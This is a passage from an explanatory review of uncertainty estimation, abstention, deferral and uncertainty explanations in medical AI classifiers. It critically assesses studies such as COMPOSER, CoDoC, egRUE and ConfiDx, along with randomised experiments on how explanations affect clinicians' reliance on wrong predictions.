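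They tested this with a classifier for nine types of tissue in bowel slides. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave a true coverage below 85%. This happens because the cut-off is the largest of ten numbers, and the probability that all ten come from the lowest 85% of the population is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. The shortfall disappeared with 200 cases. Similar calculations for the ovarian-mass clinic give a 6% chance of coverage below 85% if it calibrates on all 99 women, and 14% if it calibrates on the 39 cancers. A stronger guarantee applies to a single calibration, but Kladny and colleagues found it useful only with very large calibration sets.

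The guarantee may not hold at all at a new hospital, because the symmetry argument requires new patients to come from the same population as the calibration cases. If the new laboratory's CA125 test gives lower results, women with cancer will get lower scores, and more sets will wrongly contain only "benign". Bellotti and Zhao suggest monitoring coverage to detect such changes. If a 90% system's sets contain the true diagnosis much less than 90% of the time, the population has probably changed and the developers should recalibrate or rebuild the model. But the hospital can't measure coverage until it has the diagnoses, and a system can keep its overall coverage while getting worse for one group.

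### COMPOSER and the "indeterminate" label

A system abstains when it gives no result and leaves the case to a human. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour and can abstain.

Before COMPOSER calculates a risk score, it compares the patient's data with two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. For each set, it finds the share of patients who are at least as atypical as the new patient. If this share is 5% or less in both sets (at most five patients in a set of 100), COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate".

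COMPOSER therefore gives no prediction for patients who fit neither group. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that instead flags patients for review when it can't exclude either survival or death. That rule detects patients who resemble both groups, while COMPOSER's is meant to detect unfamiliar cases and faulty data. Without COMPOSER's rule, a patient with many missing measurements could get a low score that falsely reassures clinicians.

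COMPOSER labeled between 14% and 25% of the hourly cases "indeterminate", depending on the patient group. The rate would have been about 5% at most if new patients had closely resembled the reference sets. One reason for the difference may be that Shashikumar and colleagues did not choose the reference examples at random. They excluded examples that had too much missing data or that the model had misjudged too badly, using the cutoffs that gave the best results. An "indeterminate" patient may therefore resemble training patients whom the model misjudged, rather than being unlike the training data.

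COMPOSER made no prediction for about 20% of the hourly cases without sepsis and 8% of those with it. It runs again every hour, so it may still identify a patient with sepsis even if it makes no prediction at one hour. Across patient groups, a median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis received no prediction at any relevant hour.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit abstention with reducing false alarms by 77–85% compared with simpler models. Their model, COMPOSER, also gives less weight to old measurements, so abstention may not account for the whole difference. The size of the reduction is also in doubt. In intensive care at the second hospital system, false alarms fell by 85%, but the share of alerts that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. At similar sensitivity, that share should have risen much more, so the two figures are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

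Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego, where it began sending alerts to nurses in December 2022. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately in response to over half of the alerts. During the next five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, while a statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without the alerts.

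This is encouraging but weak evidence. The death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated improvement depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised and had no comparison group from the same months. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not examine what happened to patients who received an alert but did not have sepsis.

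The study also cannot show what abstention contributed, because both departments used the complete system. An alert appeared only when a score exceeded the threshold, so an "indeterminate" patient would presumably have looked the same to a nurse as a low-risk one. Shashikumar and colleagues had acknowledged that it wasn't obvious how staff should treat the two groups differently. They suggested dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and amount of missing data, so that the system could recommend, for example, ordering the missing tests.

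A later version of COMPOSER handles doubtful scores separately. According to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, some scores fall in a range where few alerts are correct and a higher score hardly increases the chance that an alert is correct. For patients in this range, a language model evaluates 19 possible conditions, including sepsis and illnesses that resemble it. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar cases before this step. The language model could help if it has information that the score leaves out, but it could also add errors.

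### Deferring only when a doctor would do better

Leaving a doubtful case to a doctor helps only if she is more likely to be right than the classifier. For E, a doctor who sees only the same three numbers has no obvious advantage, but one who can also see an ultrasound scan probably does.

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google DeepMind (2023) proposed with Google Research, takes clinicians' accuracy into account. It learns from past cases with a known classifier score, clinician opinion and true diagnosis. If the classifier was right 70% of the time for patients with scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and clinicians were right 85% of the time, CoDoC would leave such patients to the clinicians. If the clinicians had been right only 65% of the time, it would keep the classifier's result, even if it was uncertain.

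On data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than two human readers with an arbitrator, at the same rate of missed cancers. Google DeepMind calls the medical setting hypothetical, and the doctors' opinions came from ordinary practice. If doctors received only the cases CoDoC passed on, they might read more carefully or tire of them, and CoDoC would then need new data about their accuracy.

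### Referral in breast screening

Breast screening is well suited to abstention because radiologists spend a lot of time reading normal images. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and most images show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

Screening software can sort mammograms by risk score without a separate measure of uncertainty. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, the score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. *TRUST* (2026), a preprint on breast screening, reports that this reduced reading work by 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate. A systematic review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that sorting mammograms consistently halved radiologists' work without reducing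 detection. The review found it less promising to replace one of the two readers with software, because every disagreement between the software and the remaining reader may create work for an arbitrator. It recommends counting all human readings, including arbitration.

*TRUST* is about a more ambitious step, "certified dismissal", in which software identifies mammograms that are unlikely to need further review. Conformal prediction could set the cut-off, but to miss no more than 1% of cancers, it would need a calibration set containing at least 99 of them. If 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer, that requires the records of about 16,500 women. Even then, the cut-off would depend on the single cancer with the lowest suspicion score, and there would be about a 14% chance (0.98⁹⁹) that the true miss rate was above 2%. The software would also need a separate check for unfamiliar images, because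 a mammogram from a new type of machine could get a low score for reasons unrelated to cancer.

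## Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

A warning that a score is uncertain gives a doctor a reason to check it, but doesn't show her what to check. Depending on the cause, she might repeat a blood test, order a scan or correct a mistake in the record. Some programs are therefore designed to explain the uncertainty itself. Their output is easy to confuse with an ordinary explanation of the score, or with an estimate of how reliable that explanation is. The table shows what each of the three could look like for patient D, whose alarm was false. The interval in the last row is invented.

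| Question | Possible answer for D |
|---|---|
| Why is the score 0.38? | Compared with the clinic average, CA125 adds 1.0 to the log-odds, HE4 takes away 0.6 and age takes away 0.5 |
| Why is the result uncertain? | CA125 points towards cancer, while HE4 and age point away from it |
| How reliable is the explanation of the score? | CA125's contribution probably lies between +0.6 and +1.4 |

The input that explains a prediction can differ from the one that explains its uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one input determines the average outcome and a second determines only how widely outcomes vary around that average. SHAP gives the second input a contribution of zero because it never changes the prediction, even though it is the only reason some predictions are less reliable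 than others.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

Watson and colleagues keep Shapley's averaging over all orders, but they record how much the entropy changes when an input becomes known, rather than how much the expected score changes. The next table shows these contributions for three patients, using one imaginary average woman as the reference. Her entropy is 0.972 bits, and adding a patient's contributions to it gives that patient's entropy, apart from rounding.

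| Patient | CA125 | HE4 | Age | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.473 | −0.150 | −0.074 | 0.275 |
| B | 0 | −0.157 | −0.129 | 0.685 |
| D | +0.127 | −0.078 | −0.065 | 0.956 |

A's high CA125 makes her result more certain because her other inputs also point towards cancer. D's high CA125 makes her result less certain because it conflicts with her other two inputs. This is useful for D's doctor to know, although the doctor could have worked it out from the ordinary contributions. The entropy of a single model's prediction depends only on the score, so dividing it among the inputs adds no new evidence about the patient. B has cancer, but her doctor would read that a normal HE4 and a young age had made the result more certain.

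If the reference is a group of women instead of one woman, the developer has to choose between averaging their entropies and calculating the entropy of their average score. If half the women score 0.1 and half score 0.9, the average entropy is 0.47 bits, but the average score is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Watson and colleagues prove that the two calculations generally give different results. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) makes the more general point that the choice of which quantity to share out determines which question the explanation answers, so a screen should show the quantity as well as the reference group.

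Explaining why the models in an ensemble disagree can reveal information that a single model's score doesn't contain. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) credits Bley and colleagues with a method that calculates feature contributions separately for each model. The variance of an input's contributions across the models is that input's share of the uncertainty. If five models give HE4 about the same contribution but differ widely over CA125, the doctor learns that the training data didn't settle the effect of CA125.

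These variances can also indicate disagreement between models that produce the same score. Suppose one model gives CA125 a contribution of +1.0 and HE4 a contribution of −1.0, and another gives both inputs 0. Each input's contributions have a variance of 0.25, but the scores are equal because the differences cancel out. To detect this cancellation, the program also needs the covariance, which measures how the two contributions vary together.

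Schiller and colleagues add that the method is valid only if the explanation method is linear, uses no random sampling, and produces contributions that add up to the prediction. Integrated Gradients qualifies, but LIME and sampled versions of SHAP don't, because their random variation mixes with the models' disagreement. Agreement between methods was low in tests on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, and they conclude that no single measure is enough to judge the methods.

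*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes dividing the models' disagreement among diagnoses instead of inputs when many diagnoses are possible. Five models might agree that a tumour is malignant and disagree only about its type, which may not affect the decision to operate.

### A nearby patient with a certain result

CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) explains uncertainty by changing the patient's data rather than dividing an uncertainty score among the features. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Getting a CLUE* for neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty. They argue that a very uncertain prediction may depend on accidents such as the network's random starting weights, so an explanation of it will partly describe those accidents. In such cases, they prefer to explain the uncertainty.

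CLUE relies on a second network, a generative model trained to compress cases into a few hidden numbers, z, and to rebuild realistic cases from them. The search begins with the patient's own hidden numbers and adjusts them to minimise:

uncertainty of the classifier for the rebuilt case + distance between the rebuilt case and the patient

The explanation consists of the differences between the patient and the final case. For an unfamiliar patient, the search should end at the nearest realistic case. If the classifier's uncertainty estimate for the ten-year-old girl was high initially, the search would end at an older patient, which would identify her age as the problem.

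D's ordinary counterfactual cancels the alert but leaves her risk at about 0.30. If "certain" meant a score below 0.10 or above 0.90, her CA125 would have to fall from 140 to 43 or rise to about 910. The lower value is closer, so a search that changed only CA125 would show D's doctor a woman whose mass is almost certainly benign. The doctor could wrongly conclude that D's own mass is more likely to be benign. *δ-CLUE* (2021) reduces the chance of this mistake by producing a varied set of nearby cases instead of one.

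Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helps people predict when a network will be uncertain. Forty machine-learning graduate students, ten for each of four methods, each answered 18 questions about law-school results and criminal reoffending. For each question, they saw one case on which the network was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then judged whether it would be certain about another case. When CLUE generated the certain case, students were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% when people chose it, 62% when it was chosen at random and 53% when it came from a method based on the slope of the uncertainty. The students didn't judge whether the network's predictions were correct, which is what a clinician has to decide.

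The generative model can also introduce errors. In tests with handwritten digits, models with too little capacity rebuilt unusual digits as more typical ones, and this alone lowered the classifier's uncertainty. CLUE then highlighted details that the generative model couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had caused the uncertainty. On a scan, such a detail might be a small lesion.

### How egRUE works

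Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, avoid a separate generative model. Their method, egRUE (Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate), adds a decoder to the classifier. The calculation has four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the patient's data into a few numbers, from which the classifier makes its prediction.
2. The decoder tries to reconstruct the original data from the same numbers. The difference between each input and its reconstruction is that input's error.
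3. The program calculates how much each input contributed to the prediction, using a method called Expected Gradients. It ignores the signs and divides each contribution by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each error by its weight and adds the results.

In symbols, with xⱼ as an input, x̂ⱼ as its reconstruction and φⱼ as its contribution to the prediction:

uncertainty = Σⱼ wⱼ × |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|, where wⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

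Suppose a network with the three ovarian-mass inputs produces these values for a new patient:

| Input | Reconstruction error | Weight | Part of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA125 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| HE4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.43 |

HE4 accounts for about three-quarters of the uncertainty. If her HE4 was raised (coded as 1), the decoder reconstructed it as 0.2, which is closer to a normal result. That could happen because a raised HE4 is unusual in a woman with her other results, or because the encoder kept too little information about HE4. The total uncertainty of 0.43 isn't a probability, and it would change if the developer rescaled the inputs.

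egRUE is based on the idea that a decoder reconstructs familiar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly. It is less suited to uncertainty that arises because ill and healthy patients have similar values. If the training data contained hundreds of women with D's values, the decoder could reconstruct her almost perfectly, and egRUE would give a low uncertainty even though 38 in 100 of those women have cancer.

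### The smoker

Wang and colleagues illustrate egRUE with a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the input "smoker", 0.24 from his sex, 0.11 from drinking alcohol and 0.07 from his age. An oncologist commented that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did.

This is a sensible response and probably the best argument for this kind of explanation, but the insight came from the oncologist. The figure of 0.48 means that "smoker" had a large weight and that the decoder reconstructed it poorly, which could also happen if few people in the data smoked. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether including the number of cigarettes would have corrected the prediction. They also describe the man as otherwise healthy, with a good body mass index, although his was 17.7 and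 doctors usually count anything below 18.5 as underweight.

To decide which test to order, a program would have to consider the results each test might give. Take a woman with B's age and CA125 but no HE4 result, and assume a 40% chance that her HE4 is raised, as in the clinic overall. Her average score over the two possible results is 0.31, with an entropy of 0.89 bits. A normal HE4 would lower the entropy to 0.69, but a raised one would bring her score to 0.50 and increase the entropy to 1.00. The test is worth doing because a raised result would strengthen the case for referring her, even though it would make the classification less certain.

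### How well egRUE performed

Wang and colleagues compared egRUE with other uncertainty measures on lung cancer and colorectal cancer records from Singapore, retinal scans and images of blood cells. They report that it improved reliability, the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error, by 151–330% compared with an ensemble. The 330% comes from the colorectal data, where almost any working measure would compare well with the ensemble, because the ensemble's uncertainty tended to be lower when its errors were larger (a correlation of −0.26).

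Plain entropy is a harder comparison:

| | egRUE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer: correlation with error | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Colorectal cancer: correlation with error | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Colorectal cancer: separating right from wrong predictions (0.5 is chance) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Colorectal cancer: error rate among confident predictions | 1.6% | 0.0% |

egRUE's advantage was clearest for unfamiliar images. When Wang and colleagues mixed ordinary retinal scans with scans of diseases absent from the training data, egRUE gave the unfamiliar scan the higher uncertainty in about 98% of pairs. Entropy did so in only 39%, worse than guessing. A hospital might therefore use egRUE to detect unfamiliar cases and entropy to detect overlap.

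The claim that egRUE is robust to "false negatives" could mislead a clinician, because Wang and colleagues use the term for any confident error, including a false alarm, and not just for a missed disease. In the lung cancer data, only 1.9% of people had the disease, so the error rate could be low even if the classifier missed many cancers. A hospital would need to know how many of the people confidently predicted not to have cancer actually had it.

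Wang and colleagues also prove that egRUE sets upper and lower limits on the prediction error. The proof assumes that every layer of the network is linear and reversible, but an encoder that compresses its input isn't reversible because it discards information. The result also implies that the prediction is always correct when a patient's data is reconstructed perfectly. This can't be true, because two women with identical data would get the same prediction even if their diagnoses differed.

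### The study with five experts

To test whether the explanations help people, Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine blood-cell images. The classifier was right with low uncertainty on three, wrong with high uncertainty on three and wrong with low uncertainty on three. The experts saw the image, the prediction and the uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether their confidence in the prediction had increased, decreased or stayed the same.

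Before seeing the explanations, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses (40%), even though the uncertainty score was on the screen. Wang and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. But the experts never classified the images unaided, so some may have made the same mistake without the classifier. Wang and colleagues also don't report in the published text how many of the 12 responses were to predictions with high uncertainty. This matters because agreeing with a wrong prediction labelled as highly uncertain would be stronger evidence of over-reliance than agreeing with one labelled as reliable.

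After seeing the explanations, experts tended to become more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most dangerous because the score gives doctors no reason to doubt them. In four of those 15 responses, the explanation made the expert more confident in the wrong answer. In all four, the expert said that the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. A plausible explanation can still lead a doctor to trust a wrong prediction, although Wang and colleagues treat this match as a favourable sign.

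The study included no correct predictions with high uncertainty. The experts may simply have lost confidence whenever the screen flagged a result as highly uncertain, which would also make them doubt correct predictions. No comparison group looked at the images again without an explanation, and the study recorded changes in confidence rather than final diagnoses.

Five experts can show how people misread a display and what they find useful, as the oncologist's remark about smoking did, but they are too few to establish how often explanations improve decisions. Treating the 30 responses as independent gives the 40% a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23–59%. The interval should probably be wider, because each expert answered six times and each image appeared five times, so the responses weren't independent.

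### Naming the missing evidence

Doctors often describe uncertainty in terms of what they have yet to establish. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, ConfiDx, to do the same. They define a diagnosis as uncertain if the patient's notes don't contain enough evidence to meet the official diagnostic criteria, rather than defining uncertainty statistically. The explanation identifies the unmet criterion.

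Zhou and colleagues used 24,367 hospital notes covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system. They hid some of the evidence in half of the notes, and experts checked that the most likely diagnosis stayed the same. The team then trained four open models, each with about 70 billion parameters, to give the diagnosis and the evidence for it, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and state what was missing.

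In one case, the notes suggested acute liver failure but didn't rule out a history of cirrhosis. ConfiDx gave the correct diagnosis and identified the missing information. This matters because a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis can look similar and needs different treatment. A preprint with the same title (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the untrained model's answer, which gave a diagnosis of severe metabolic acidosis and described the information as sufficient.

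ConfiDx was much better at detecting that evidence was missing than at identifying which evidence. It recognised 59–66% of the incomplete notes, compared with at most 6% for the untrained models. But only 21–25% of its explanations of the missing evidence were correct, and only 14–19% for diseases absent from its training. A doctor could use its warning as a prompt to check the criteria herself, but shouldn't assume that its explanation is right.

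On a small set of published case reports, ConfiDx recognised uncertainty with 80–90% accuracy, compared with 45–65% for commercial models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Newer commercial models may do better. The training notes also differ from real records, which contain conflicting and outdated findings as well as missing ones.

In a test with 200 cases, clinicians first made a diagnosis. ConfiDx received this diagnosis along with the notes, and the clinicians reconsidered after reading its answer. One group, a liver specialist and an emergency doctor working together, recognised uncertainty 10.7% better with ConfiDx and explained it 26.3% better, but their diagnoses hardly improved. Nobody measured how much they would have improved by reconsidering the cases without ConfiDx.

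The published counts suggest that ConfiDx could also be used to signal when a diagnosis should be reconsidered. This group's first diagnosis was wrong in 28 of the 42 cases (67%) where ConfiDx disagreed with it, compared with 10 of the 158 (6%) where ConfiDx agreed. A disagreement doesn't mean that ConfiDx's own diagnosis was right.

### Intervals around feature contributions

An explanation of a score can be uncertain too, because Kernel SHAP and LIME use a limited number of altered copies of the patient's data. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesSHAP and BayesLIME, which add a credible interval to each input's contribution, a range that should contain the contribution with a stated probability. For one person in a dataset of criminal defendants, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no input was clearly the most important,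 but one input was when the methods used 2,000 copies.

Slack and colleagues checked how often a 95% interval from 100 copies contained the value calculated from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals did so 91–97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88–98%, depending on the data. The width of the intervals shrinks towards zero as the program makes more copies, and halving it takes about four times as many. The intervals therefore measure how precisely the program has calculated the explanation, not how uncertain the patient's diagnosis is. A narrow interval doesn't mean that the explanation is faithful, because LIME's simple formula may fit a complicated classifier badly even with many copies.

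A bootstrap can show whether an explanation depends on which patients happened to be in the training data. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the records, allowing repeats, and retrains the classifier. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 950 values of a feature's contribution give a 95% interval. Developers can also apply the bootstrap to the explanation method alone. CXPlain, which *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) uses for comparison, trains a separate model to produce explanations and bootstraps that model. Its intervals don't include the effect of retraining the classifier.

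Suppose a neural network gives D's age a contribution of −0.5 to her log-odds. The intervals might be:

| Source of the interval | 95% interval for age |
|---|---|
| 100 altered copies | −1.1 to +0.1 |
| 10,000 altered copies | −0.56 to −0.44 |
| 1,000 retrained classifiers | −1.1 to +0.1 |

The first interval includes zero only because the program made too few copies, which more computing can fix. More computing can't narrow the last interval much, because there isn't enough information in the patient records to tell whether D's age lowered her score. In that case, the screen should leave the direction open, for example by showing a grey bar instead of a blue one. The bar should stay, because the other contributions alone wouldn't add up to her score.

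An input whose interval includes zero may still matter. D's log-odds are only 0.35 above the alert threshold. An interval from −0.02 to +0.02 for her age would mean that it hardly mattered, but one from −1.1 to +0.1 includes values that would cancel the alert. When there are many inputs, an interval can also exclude zero by chance. If 20 inputs had no real effect, about one of their 95% intervals would do so.

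The interval also depends on the reference group. With the clinic average as the reference, B's CA125 contributes zero in every retrained version of the ovarian-mass formula, so the interval has zero width. If retraining varied the weight of CA125 between 0.6 and 1.4, the interval with benign masses as the reference would run from +0.6 to +1.4, and the doctor would see good evidence that B's CA125 had raised her score.

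## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions

An explanation can be faithful, easy to read and popular with doctors without changing their decisions. To test whether it helps them reject wrong predictions, researchers have to show some clinicians the prediction with the explanation and others the prediction alone, then compare the two groups' decisions on cases the classifier gets wrong. They also have to compare decisions on cases it gets right, because otherwise an explanation that made doctors suspicious of every prediction would look like a success.

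Few studies test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that 15 didn't mention explanations at all. Two showed explanations to the people using the software, and none of the 20 tested whether explanations affected decisions.

Researchers measure trust more often than safety. In another systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust found that explanations improved it. Only six studies measured safety. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence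 in their own diagnoses.

Explanations can increase doctors' trust and average accuracy without helping them reject more wrong predictions. Most experiments include more right predictions than wrong ones, so an explanation that leads doctors to follow every prediction will raise their average accuracy.

### Two reliance rates

An experiment can measure appropriate reliance directly if each clinician gives an answer before and after seeing the system's. Suppose A's doctor first decides not to refer her, then sees the alert and changes her mind. She has adopted right advice. If B's doctor first decides to refer her and sticks to that decision although the system raises no alert, she has kept a right judgement. Counting such cases gives two rates:

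right advice adopted = answers changed from wrong to right / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

right judgements kept = right answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A doctor who ignores the system scores 0% on the first rate and 100% on the second, and a doctor who always follows it scores the reverse. If a doctor follows its advice at random, the two rates add up to about 100%, however often the doctor follows it. A higher total suggests that the doctor can tell right advice from wrong.

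Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates in 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each dermatologist judged 24 skin lesions on a sliding scale from benign to malignant, then saw the system's advice on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers made the advice wrong for five of the lesions.

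| First answer | Advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| right | wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |
| right | right | 2,853 | 2,847 (99.8%) |
| wrong | wrong | 546 | 3 (0.5%) |

The dermatologists switched to correct advice in 10% of the cases where their own judgement was wrong, and kept their own correct judgement in 86% of the cases where the advice was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

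The two rates add up to 96%, which is slightly worse than deferring to the advice at random. The scoring probably exaggerates the problem, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer in the middle of the scale as wrong. For a benign lesion, moving the slider from 38 to 45 could turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas correcting a confident mistake meant moving it across the whole middle section. On average, the dermatologists moved the slider slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. The endoscopists whom Roser and colleagues tested on Barrett's oesophagus did a little better on the same two rates, with 36% and 71%.

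As the last row of the table shows, the dermatologists gave 625 wrong final answers after wrong advice, but they had already been wrong in 543 of these cases. They abandoned a right answer in only the other 82. A warning that the advice was wrong might have prevented those 82 errors, but it would not have supplied the right answer in the other 543 cases.

Dermatologists who trusted the system more adopted more of its correct advice but kept fewer of their own correct judgements. Trust apparently made them more willing to follow the system without making them better at judging when it was right. The study offers a way to measure the effect of explanations, but it provides no evidence of that effect because the dermatologists received none.

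### Heat maps for biased predictions

Regulators have called for explanations partly because they expect clinicians to use them to catch a classifier's mistakes. A randomised experiment tested this expectation between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

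Each clinician first judged two cases without a model's predictions, and their average accuracy was 73.0%. They then judged six cases with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows the change from their unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Ordinary model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
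| Prediction alone | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction with heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2, so the heat maps might have prevented more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. Most of the harm probably remained, because clinicians with heat maps were still clearly less accurate than they had been with no help.

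This was a fair test of the regulators' hope, since the model had a consistent fault that an explanation might have exposed. One likely reason for the disappointing result is that heat maps show which parts of the input influenced a prediction, but not what the model detected there.

### Boxes and example images

Another American experiment, run between April and September 2022, compared two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious program, which was right about six and wrong about two.

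One group saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the program had found it similar to the patient's. The researchers called the box a local explanation and the example a global one, because the example illustrated how the program worked in general, but both displays concerned one patient's result. Radiologists created the boxes and chose the examples, so the experiment tested how people respond to well-made displays but didn't test how well a program can produce them.

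| | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The researchers assigned the wrong advice at random, so the gap between the two rows shows how strongly the advice influenced the physicians. The gap was 69 percentage points with boxes and 59 with example images. Most of this difference came from readings where the advice was right. The 2.5-point difference after wrong advice could easily be due to chance, because only 429 readings involved wrong advice.

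Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice when it came with a box and 23 seconds when it came with an example. They agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. The physicians did not rate the boxes as significantly more useful, so a survey would not have shown the effect.

Every physician in this experiment received an explanation, so the results can't show whether either display was better than the advice alone. They do suggest that the display that makes correct advice easiest to accept may also discourage physicians from checking the advice.

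### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation with a prediction alone. The participants were 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final article under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

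The lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or reasons written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy when participants had the classifier's help.

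| Display | All images | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the classifier was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons were best on average only because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If it had been correct on half of the images and the effects had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen by 3.0 points with the prediction alone and by 3.9 with written reasons. The two displays would give the same average if the classifier were correct on about 58% of the images.

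When the classifier was wrong, written reasons lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035), but the four displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. The consistent order across the columns still makes it likely that the explanations mostly made people more willing to follow the classifier.

This is partly because GPT-4V wrote the reasons without access to the classifier's calculations. The researchers gave it the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis, so its reasons were plausible but not faithful to how the classifier had reached it. For a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had called a melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, so a lay reader could see it in the photograph and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

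The similar images all had the predicted diagnosis, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a search of all classes.

The participants were also poor judges of an explanation's quality. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but its explanation was rated poor, participants followed written reasons more readily than heat maps or similar images. Xu and colleagues suggest that fluent text takes less effort to accept than a heat map, which the reader has to interpret.

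### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, and one of their diagnoses was right for 16.1%. With the classifier's help, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

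Written reasons seemed to help the physicians least. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference is not statistically significant. The preprint gives a p-value of 0.268 and a confidence interval that runs from 20.7 points worse with written reasons to 4.4 points better. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but doesn't mention that the difference could be due to chance.

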